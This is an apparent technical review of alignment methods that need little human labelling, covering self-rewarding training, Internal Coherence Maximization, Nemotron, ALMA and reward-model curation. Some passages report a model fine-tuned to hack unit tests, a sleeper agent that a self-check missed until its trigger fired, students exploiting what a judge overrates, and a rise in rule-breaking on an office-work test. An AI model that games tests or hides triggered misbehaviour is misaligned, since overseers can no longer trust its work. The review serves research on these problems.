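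The model's judgment improved much less than its win rate. Of the 16.6 points gained in the second column, 13.6 came from human rankings and only three from self-training. If each of the 541 test examples was a single answer, three points is about 15 pairs out of 500, which could easily be chance. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered far more. With a different five-point prompt, the model trained only on demonstrations agreed with people 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%.

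Despite its name, the method also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons, wrote the requests, although an appendix reports that the model in training could write them instead. Claude 2, a proprietary model, wrote none of the training data, but it helped choose the final weights by comparing checkpoints to decide when each round of DPO should stop.

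### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues stopped after the third iteration and expected the improvement to level off eventually. Between the first and third iterations, accuracy had already fallen from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, though it stayed about the same on MMLU.

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports that repeated DPO tends to saturate after several rounds, whether people or models label the pairs. One reason is that useful pairs run out. On a problem with a checkable answer, a pair needs one correct and one incorrect attempt. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts include both is

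$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k.$$

With four attempts, this is 88% when $p=0.5$, but only 19% when $p=0.95$ and 4% when $p=0.01$. As training proceeds, the problems of medium difficulty become easy and the hardest ones remain too hard. The paper's remedy was to add new problems each round. This gave steady improvement, but it requires a source of new problems.

Open-ended requests have a similar difficulty. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) measured how the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers grew more alike as self-rewarding training went on. For one pair, the DPO gradient has the form

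$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. When the two answers become nearly the same, the bracket approaches zero and the model stops learning. The paper's fix takes rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and chosen answers from a further-trained version. This widens the gap within each pair, much as delta learning does with two models of different sizes.

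*AIPO* (2024) also attributes the problem to pairs that are too similar, but argues that they can make the gradient too large, because DPO forces apart two answers that the model considers likely. It connects this to the finding that repeated DPO on a model's own answers strongly tends to make them longer. The two papers disagree about whether training stalls or overshoots, but a developer could see both, since a model might learn to write longer answers before its answers become too similar for it to learn anything else from them.

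Another problem is that if the judge stays the same while the student improves, the student can learn what the judge overrates. Meta-Rewarding, a later method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), has the model also evaluate its own evaluations and trains on the better ones. It needs a separate correction for length, so training the judge isn't enough to remove its bias.

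The strongest argument for repeated rounds is theoretical. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single update can fail badly when the starting model is weak, but that the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. The remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the amount of data, $n$, halves it. The paper attributes this to training, which steers the model towards internal consistency. The result makes instability less of a concern, but a model can also become consistent about something false.

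### When a judge prefers text like its own

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Preference leakage is a related bias towards models trained on the outputs of the judge or a closely related model. ALMoST's evaluation may contain an example, since GPT-4 rated Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, higher than human workers did.

In self-rewarding training, the judge wrote every answer it scores. A fixed bonus for its own text would cancel out, but a bonus for answers that are especially typical of the model would not. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge adds $\gamma\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ to each score, where $\pi_t$ is the model at round $t$. If each round measures the KL penalty from the latest model, ideal training gives

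$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}.$$

With $\gamma/\beta=0.2$, an answer that starts out three times as likely as the other becomes 6.7 times as likely after three rounds. Its share rises from 75% to 87%, though it is no better than the other answer. The size of the bonus is invented, but the calculation shows how a slight preference for familiar text can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

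A judge that shares the student's weights can still catch some bad behaviour. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to hack coding tasks. This kind of training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. During training, a frozen copy of the model checked whether its answers were ethical, and DPO steered the model away from those that failed. The model's alignment score was 91, compared with 85 without the check. A larger Qwen model gave those scores, so preference leakage may have affected them.

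Kolář also tested a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger. The self-check found nothing to correct until the trigger activated the behaviour, because the model's visible answers were fine before then.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Self-rewarding training needed human rankings to teach the model to judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to get labels from a base model without showing it any correct ones. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels each claim in a set as true or false, choosing the labels that fit together best according to the model.

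Write $D$ for a set of $N$ claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The first part of ICM's score is mutual predictability:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

To calculate one term, the algorithm puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and measures the probability that the model gives claim $i$ its current label. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow one rule that the model recognizes.

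One such rule is to call everything true. After a long run of claims marked "True", a base model expects another "True", whatever the next claim is. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels of claims $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. For example, "answer A is better than B" and "answer B is better than A" can't both be true. The total score is

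$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D),$$

with $\alpha$ setting the weight of predictability.

### Four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The next table compares four ways to label them. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity every label in a row has the same probability.

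| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ with $\alpha=1$ | $U$ with $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

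Calling everything true is the most predictable labelling, but it contains two contradictions, and the double sum counts each one twice. With $\alpha=1$, the sensible labels in the first row have the highest score.

With $\alpha=50$, the team's usual starting value, the trivial labels score higher in this example because the penalty is too small. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. When it finds a contradictory pair, it tries each allowed combination of labels and keeps the one with the best score. If claims 3 and 4 already have the right labels and claims 1 and 2 are both marked true, ICM compares "true, false" with "false, true" for claims 1 and 2 and picks the second.

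The second row of the table is a more serious problem, because it reverses every label without creating a contradiction. ICM can reject it only if the model treats "more harmless" as a less natural description of the reversed pattern, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a model gives the first row a probability of 80%, the second 20% and everything else zero. Any three labels then determine the fourth with certainty in both rows, so both have a mutual predictability of exactly zero and ICM can't distinguish them.

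*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses a closely related score that sums the log probability of each label given only the labels before it. By the chain rule, this sum is the log probability of the whole labelling, which is −0.22 for the first row and −1.61 for the second. The sensible labels therefore score higher, but a widespread misconception would too if the model gave it 80% probability.

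### How the search works

A thousand claims have $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so ICM searches step by step.

- It starts with a few randomly labelled claims, usually eight.
- At each step it samples a claim, favouring those logically related to claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely.
- It repairs any contradictions that the new label causes and calculates the change in score, $\Delta$.
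- It keeps the new labels if the score rose. Otherwise it keeps them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. If a change lowers $\mathcal{P}$ by 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 50, then $\Delta$ is −5, and the algorithm accepts the change 61% of the time at first and about 2% after a thousand steps. Accepting such changes early lets the algorithm escape from a poor start, and it can also return to a claim later and change its label. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

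### Tests on mathematics, truthfulness and preferences

Wen and colleagues labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples for each of three main tests, then fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on the labels. The task in GSM8K verification is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, and in TruthfulQA it is to judge whether an answer is true. The third test uses the Alpaca preference data, in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The team also tested whether a model could identify which of two blog posts a man had written.

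| Test | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca preferences | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM, which uses the base model's own judgment, nearly matched the reference labels on tasks with a correct answer. It did better than labels from GPT-4o, a proprietary model, in every row.

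On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels worked better than training on human labels. The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of four people, while each human training label came from only one person. ICM's labels were therefore better than single annotators' labels for training a model to predict what several people would prefer. This doesn't show that the model's judgment is better than people's.

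The gender test is a clearer case of a model outperforming annotators, because the authors had reported their own gender. Five recruited annotators were right about 60% of the time, roughly 20 percentage points below ICM.

Without the contradiction rule, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA. Another experiment compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better, perhaps because ICM's mistakes fit how the model understands the task. Such mistakes are also hard to remove, because the model's own judgment can't identify them as wrong.

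ICM also fails when the model has no reason to apply the intended concept. In a test that defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. The model had learned what the sun is but couldn't infer that mentioning it was the criterion.

### A Claude assistant without human preference labels

Anthropic, where most of the ICM team worked, also used the method to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The company trained a reward model on ICM's labels and used it to guide reinforcement learning. It trained a second assistant with a reward model based on its production-grade human labels.

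The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. Anthropic's production reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both. That grader was probably trained on human labels, which could favour the human-supervised assistant, but it also belongs to the model family that produced ICM's labels.

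ICM does less well in comparisons between reward models. When the team trained Claude 4 Sonnet as a reward model on 5,000 preference pairs, human labels gave better results on average than ICM's labels. On two hard parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The ICM model beat the human-supervised one by 6% when it had 5,000 unlabelled pairs and the other had only 512 labelled ones. At the rates assumed earlier for Llama 2, however, 5,000 human labels would cost about $13,000, which Anthropic can easily afford.

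For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels. In a separate Haiku experiment with production data, the assistant trained with ICM won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. Better base models produced better ICM labels, but the stronger model also made better use of human labels.

The team still supplied the response pairs, which came from Anthropic's production data, and wrote the contradiction rules and the question about which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to write any constitution and check that the model interprets it as intended.

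### Simpler methods and a failed replication

ICM's complicated search may be unnecessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that a few randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a base model given no examples and one given many correctly labeled examples. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what the task is and how to format its reply.

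Their best simple method asks the model for labels, removes contradictions, puts the results in the prompt and asks again. This closed 83% to 100% of the same gap. It labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM needed hours to label 256 on four high-end GPUs because it rechecks all the labels so far at every step.

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM's official code with settings its developers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels, and ICM is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Other researchers told the team they had had similar trouble. However, one of ICM's developers had reproduced the original findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code, so the method can work, though perhaps not reliably.

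ICM's TruthfulQA score also depended partly on the correct labels. The contradiction rule used them to group each question's true answers together and its false answers together, without revealing which group was which. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were all in one group. A model that can identify London as a capital can then mark Saint Petersburg false without any information about that city. This leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, since ICM did only moderately worse without the rule.

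The comparison with correct labels depends on the training sets being small. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels added roughly another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They didn't test ICM at that size. They attribute the difference to the model learning something new from a large set of correct labels, which it can't do from labels based on its own judgment.

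### Moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." They used four open-weight base models and compared the labels with crowdworkers' judgments in the Norm Bank collection. The labels matched these judgments at least 81% of the time for every model.

It did less well on some kinds of moral question. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a second benchmark rose from 65% to 86% for everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% for utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two situations. With Mistral 7B, accuracy reached 96% for everyday morality and again only 60% for utilitarian questions.

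The team then used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a first reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, slightly less accurate than one trained on human labels. A language model trained with the final reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. That margin is hard to interpret because the less accurate reward model produced the winner and the description of the comparison doesn't identify the judge.

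These scores measure agreement with the people who wrote and labelled the benchmarks. The second benchmark used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and took its longer cases from Reddit. Base models are trained on a lot of text from similar people, so ICM may be recovering their conventions. If those conventions are unfair to someone, the labels can be unfair even when they are coherent and accurate by this measure.

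Alizadeh and colleagues did find fewer signs of social bias with ICM. Their test pairs human rights with different groups and counts an error when a model fails to affirm a right. The error rate was 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. However, some statements say that a group has a right today, and a model might deny one because the group is treated badly. Errors were much rarer for statements that people should have the right.

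### When something else is easier to see than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make self-labelling look easier than it is. They tested the simple method of repeated labelling and methods that look for truth in a model's activations, but not ICM.

They first added distractions to GSM8K. When they wrote in the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. They also tested prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods consistently sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

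The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, they scored the opinions about as decisively as the sums, even though an opinion such as "taxes should be lower" has no correct label. A reward model trained on such labels would treat one side of a political dispute as fact.

In a third test, methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe, as they would be in practice. Each method was scored on how often it rated a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. Most methods scored 75% or less. The exception, which had learned from a small labelled dataset of easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

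Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. If developers use a model's own labels because people can't judge the task, they also have no correct labels to check the model's against. The score that ICM maximizes may be just as high when the labels are wrong.

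## Starting from a small set of human labels: Nemotron-4 340B and ALMA

A few thousand human labels can provide a standard from outside the model, which self-labelling lacks. It is less clear how many labels a developer needs. ALMoST reports using 18 annotations, while Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. In 2024, Nvidia used about 20,000 human-annotated examples for Nemotron-4 340B, and a team at Meta used 9,000 for ALMA.

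### Nvidia's 20,000 examples

Nemotron-4 340B is an open-weight model with 340 billion parameters. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data used to align it. People annotated 20,000 examples. Half were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, was used to train a reward model and for preference training.

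The 98% figure depends heavily on code. Fine-tuning began with about 800,000 synthetic coding examples and continued with 200,000 examples of mostly general tasks. If all 10,000 human examples for fine-tuning went into the second stage, they made up 5% of it. Nvidia also used human work beyond the 20,000, including real users' requests to chatbots, mathematics problems with known answers, and question-answering data that people had annotated for other projects.

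The reward model scores each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then combines the five scores in a weighted sum. Nvidia found that this method distinguished helpfulness from length better than training on which of two answers was preferred. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the reward model scored 92.0%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. On the hardest chat questions, it scored 87.1%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o.

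That is high accuracy from 10,000 examples, but the model did less well on a group of older preference datasets that Nvidia hadn't trained it on. It scored 67.4% on them, while a reward model from Cohere scored 78.2%.

Nvidia first used an LLM judge to rank synthetic answers, then switched to the reward model because it was more accurate. The reward model also filtered synthetic conversations and picked out pairs whose chosen answer was good enough to imitate. In the last stage, Nvidia used the size of its scores as well as their order. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, even when the rejected one was nearly as good. Nvidia's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, aims for

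$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} = \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

For the two moon-landing answers, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, the target gap is 0.8 with Nvidia's setting of $\eta=1$. If training widens the gap beyond that, the loss rises again. Three rounds of this training raised the model's IFEval score from 61.7% to 79.9%. But the student now learns the reward model's errors about how much better an answer is, as well as its errors about which is better.

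### Each model generates data for the next

The first round of synthetic data came from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1, an open-weight model from Mistral. Nvidia used this data to align a checkpoint of Nemotron-4 340B from partway through pretraining. The aligned checkpoint outperformed Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to generate the data for aligning a later checkpoint. Nvidia calls this process iterative weak-to-strong alignment and concludes that a model can outperform the one that generated its training data.

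However, even the student's early checkpoint was a stronger base model than the one behind Mixtral-Instruct, and the base model kept improving between rounds. Better data and a better base model therefore both contributed, and comparing the successive models doesn't separate their effects. The result fits the view that alignment mostly brings out existing abilities. Mistral had also aligned Mixtral before Nvidia used it, so any human data used for that should be added to the 20,000 examples.

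### Nvidia's models of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia has since relied much more on other companies' open-weight models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports over 18 million samples for supervised fine-tuning, with answers from gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and others. Some of these answers promoted nationalistic narratives, so Nvidia removed any that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values".

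Nvidia used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, but still relied on human preferences for general chat. It trained a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as a reward model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. The training data combined human annotations from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), votes by users of the comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety data.

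The student then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Nvidia gave the reward model only the final answers, but the student's hidden reasoning still grew rapidly longer during training. Nvidia then added a reward for brevity within each group of 16, which cut verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

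The 2026 models follow a similar pattern. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses RLHF after training on checkable tasks to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5 wrote several answers to each request and Nvidia's reward model picked the best. Nvidia also worked with data vendors on hard research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer.

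*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the new teacher for mathematics and science. If Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3, as the White House official alleged, then Nemotron learns indirectly from a proprietary model.

### ALMA

In *ALMA* ("Alignment with Minimal Annotation"), Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues at Meta (2024) tried to align a model without using already aligned models as teachers. They started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 ratings of answers.

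ALMA's demonstrations come from Daring-Anteater, an open dataset, and the paper describes them as human-labelled. If a model wrote some of those answers, ALMA relied indirectly on a teacher model. The team collected new ratings by having Llama models write two answers to each of 2,000 prompts and asking annotators to score each answer from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding").

**Prompts.** The base model is given three to five seed prompts and writes another, as in Self-Instruct. Repeating this produced 100 million different prompts, but too many were common requests, such as planning a three-day trip, so the team grouped them into a million clusters using the model's internal representations. Each training round takes one new prompt from each of 50,000 clusters, which makes rare requests more likely to be selected.

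ALMA samples 200 answers for each prompt, where earlier projects usually sampled 10 to 20. The answers come in equal shares from the latest model and two early models, which were fine-tuned on the seed demonstrations with different random seeds. The team saw more made-up content when only the latest model wrote the answers, but mixing the models barely changed the benchmark score, which was 7.55 out of 10 with mixing and 7.53 without.

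**Scores.** A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't rank 200 answers well, because at least 19 of them must share a score. ALMA uses the same probability-weighted average as Google's experiments with direct AI feedback, so an answer might score 9.21 instead of 9.

In self-distillation, the judge rates 20,000 synthetic answers and then trains on its own ratings. The table shows the judge's RewardBench accuracy after the team added each part.

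| Judge | All questions | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples, whole-number scores | 49.2% | 37.2% |
| After training on 4,000 human ratings | 66.9% | 35.7% |
| With averaged scores | 84.6% | 55.0% |
| After self-distillation | 86.3% | 53.7% |

Averaging the scores raised accuracy as much as the human ratings had, without further annotation. Part of this gain probably comes from breaking ties, since the judges that gave whole-number scores did worse on hard chat questions than the 50% expected from random guessing. Even the final judge is barely better than guessing on these questions, while Nvidia's reward model scored 87.1%. Nvidia had more human data and a base model over 40 times larger, so the difference can't be attributed to labels alone.

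In each round, the judge picks the best of the 200 answers to every prompt. The team then fine-tunes the original base model on the seed demonstrations and all the answers picked so far. Starting again from the base model avoids building on an overfitted model. Ten rounds gave the results below. GPT-4o and Armo, an open reward model, scored the answers out of ten.

| Model | GPT-4o's score | Armo's score | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
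|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, with three examples | 4.00 | 3.95 | 1.1% |
| After the seed demonstrations | 7.94 | 7.78 | not reported |
| ALMA, final | 8.22 | 8.34 | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 | 22.9% |

ALMA nearly matched Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained using millions of human annotations, according to Yasunaga and colleagues. The comparison covers general helpfulness and accuracy. The team didn't explore safety in depth and doesn't claim that the two models are equal on other tasks. All the scores come from models. Armo, a reward model from outside the project, also influenced the recipe because the team used it throughout development.

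ALMA replaced human labels with computation. Its ten rounds required 100 million answers, and the whole process used 512 GPUs for about five days. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, this would cost about $123,000, enough to pay for nearly 50,000 human comparisons at the rates assumed earlier for Llama 2. ALMA is still much cheaper than a million comparisons, which would cost about $2.6 million, but a university group may find 50,000 labels easier to obtain than 512 GPUs.

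### How much the seed contributed

Whether the seed demonstrations or self-training mattered more depends on the comparison. The score GPT-4o gave the model rose by 4.22 points from the base version to the final one, and 3.94 of those points, over 90%, came from the 5,000 seed demonstrations. But after the seed demonstrations the model was still 0.31 points behind Llama 3 8B Instruct, and self-training closed 0.28 points of that gap, about 90%.

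The first figure probably overstates the seed's value, because almost any decent demonstrations would get a base model to behave like an assistant, which greatly raises its scores. The second figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to buy more labels, and it suggests that self-training can replace many of them. However, it also includes the effect of the 4,000 human ratings, because they trained the judge that selected every answer. Yasunaga and colleagues leave the effect of a smaller, larger or different seed to future work, so ALMA shows that 9,000 examples can be enough, but not that they are the minimum.

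### What more human labels add

The best measurements of this come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company Skywork AI curated 26 million preference pairs from public datasets. People labelled a small set, and language models, given similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts, labelled the rest.

The reward model in training directed the work. The team tested it on human-labelled pairs and looked for new pairs like the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. If it gave the correct answer a probability $p$, they retrieved

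$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

A pair that the reward model got wrong therefore led to eight similar ones, and a pair it got right with 95% confidence led to only one. After eight rounds, the remaining millions of pairs went through automatic filtering and labelling.

The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The gain didn't come from the quantity of data alone, since in one experiment adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model.

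Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different labellers to see what the human labels added. The reward model improved by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 when people did. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points over using the models alone. So human labels can help as examples for an LLM judge, though less than having people check the pairs directly.

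The way people worked mattered even more. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, other tools and a strict procedure | 3.2 points |

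The first gain is too small to trust, because the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. An annotator who only reads two answers and picks one may add little more than an LLM judge does. The large gain came from people who looked up facts and had code run before deciding. They could also consult language models, and models had drafted the descriptions and guidelines, so these labels weren't purely human. The experiment didn't include a model working alone with the same tools, which might have achieved part of the gain at lower cost.

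Choosing the right pairs helps too. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared ways to use a small labelling budget. The best method, which resembles a Swiss chess tournament where players with similar results are matched, clearly outperformed random pairs. The Bradley–Terry model may explain this. If people prefer one answer with probability $p$, the information a single comparison gives about the gap between the two scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time, so the even match gives about five times as much information.

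In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained Nvidia's model separately on five sets of expert-written tasks to measure what such tasks add. Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points across 12 benchmarks, although one of the smaller gains could be due to chance. For four of the five sets, OpenAI's proprietary GPT-6.1 Sol judged the answers against the experts' rubrics or reference answers.

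These gains are impressive for a model that had already been through Nvidia's full alignment process. But the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such data, and the largest gain was on a benchmark that Surge built. The coding gains didn't extend to SWE-bench Verified, where the score fell by 0.5 points. Training on documents also raised the share of tasks in which the model broke the rules of an office-work test, from 34.7% to 40.0%. More importantly, Mehta and Chen compared training on expert tasks with no further training. Testing whether the experts were necessary would require a comparison with model-written tasks, like those in SIGMA.

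### When the seed is biased

ALMA used 4,000 ratings to select 500,000 answers, or 125 for each rating. If its annotators shared a preference for confident or long answers, that bias could affect the whole selection.

Sampling more answers makes this worse. Under the simple normal model used earlier for ALMoST, the highest-scoring of ten answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score, and the highest-scoring of 200 is 2.75 above it. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length, the selected answer will on average be 0.46 standard deviations longer than the mean with ten samples and 0.82 longer with 200. The same calculation applies to quality, so sampling more answers amplifies the effects of the judge's good judgment and its biases in the same proportion. ALMA's result on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, is some reassurance about length bias, but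 it would not reveal a bias that GPT-4 shares with the judge.

More AI labels can't remove such a bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a developer with some human labels and a larger number of AI labels, which are biased whenever the AI's preferences differ from people's. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 50% of the time and the judge prefers it 55% of the time. A million of the judge's labels will still give about 55%. A random sample of 100 human labels is about as accurate, with a standard error of five percentage points, and a sample of 2,500 has a standard error of one point.

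That is a strong reason to keep some human labels out of training and use them to check the judge. A few thousand labels won't catch every rare failure, but they can measure a common bias before it spreads through a synthetic dataset. They need to come from people who didn't label the seed data, or the check will share the seed's biases.
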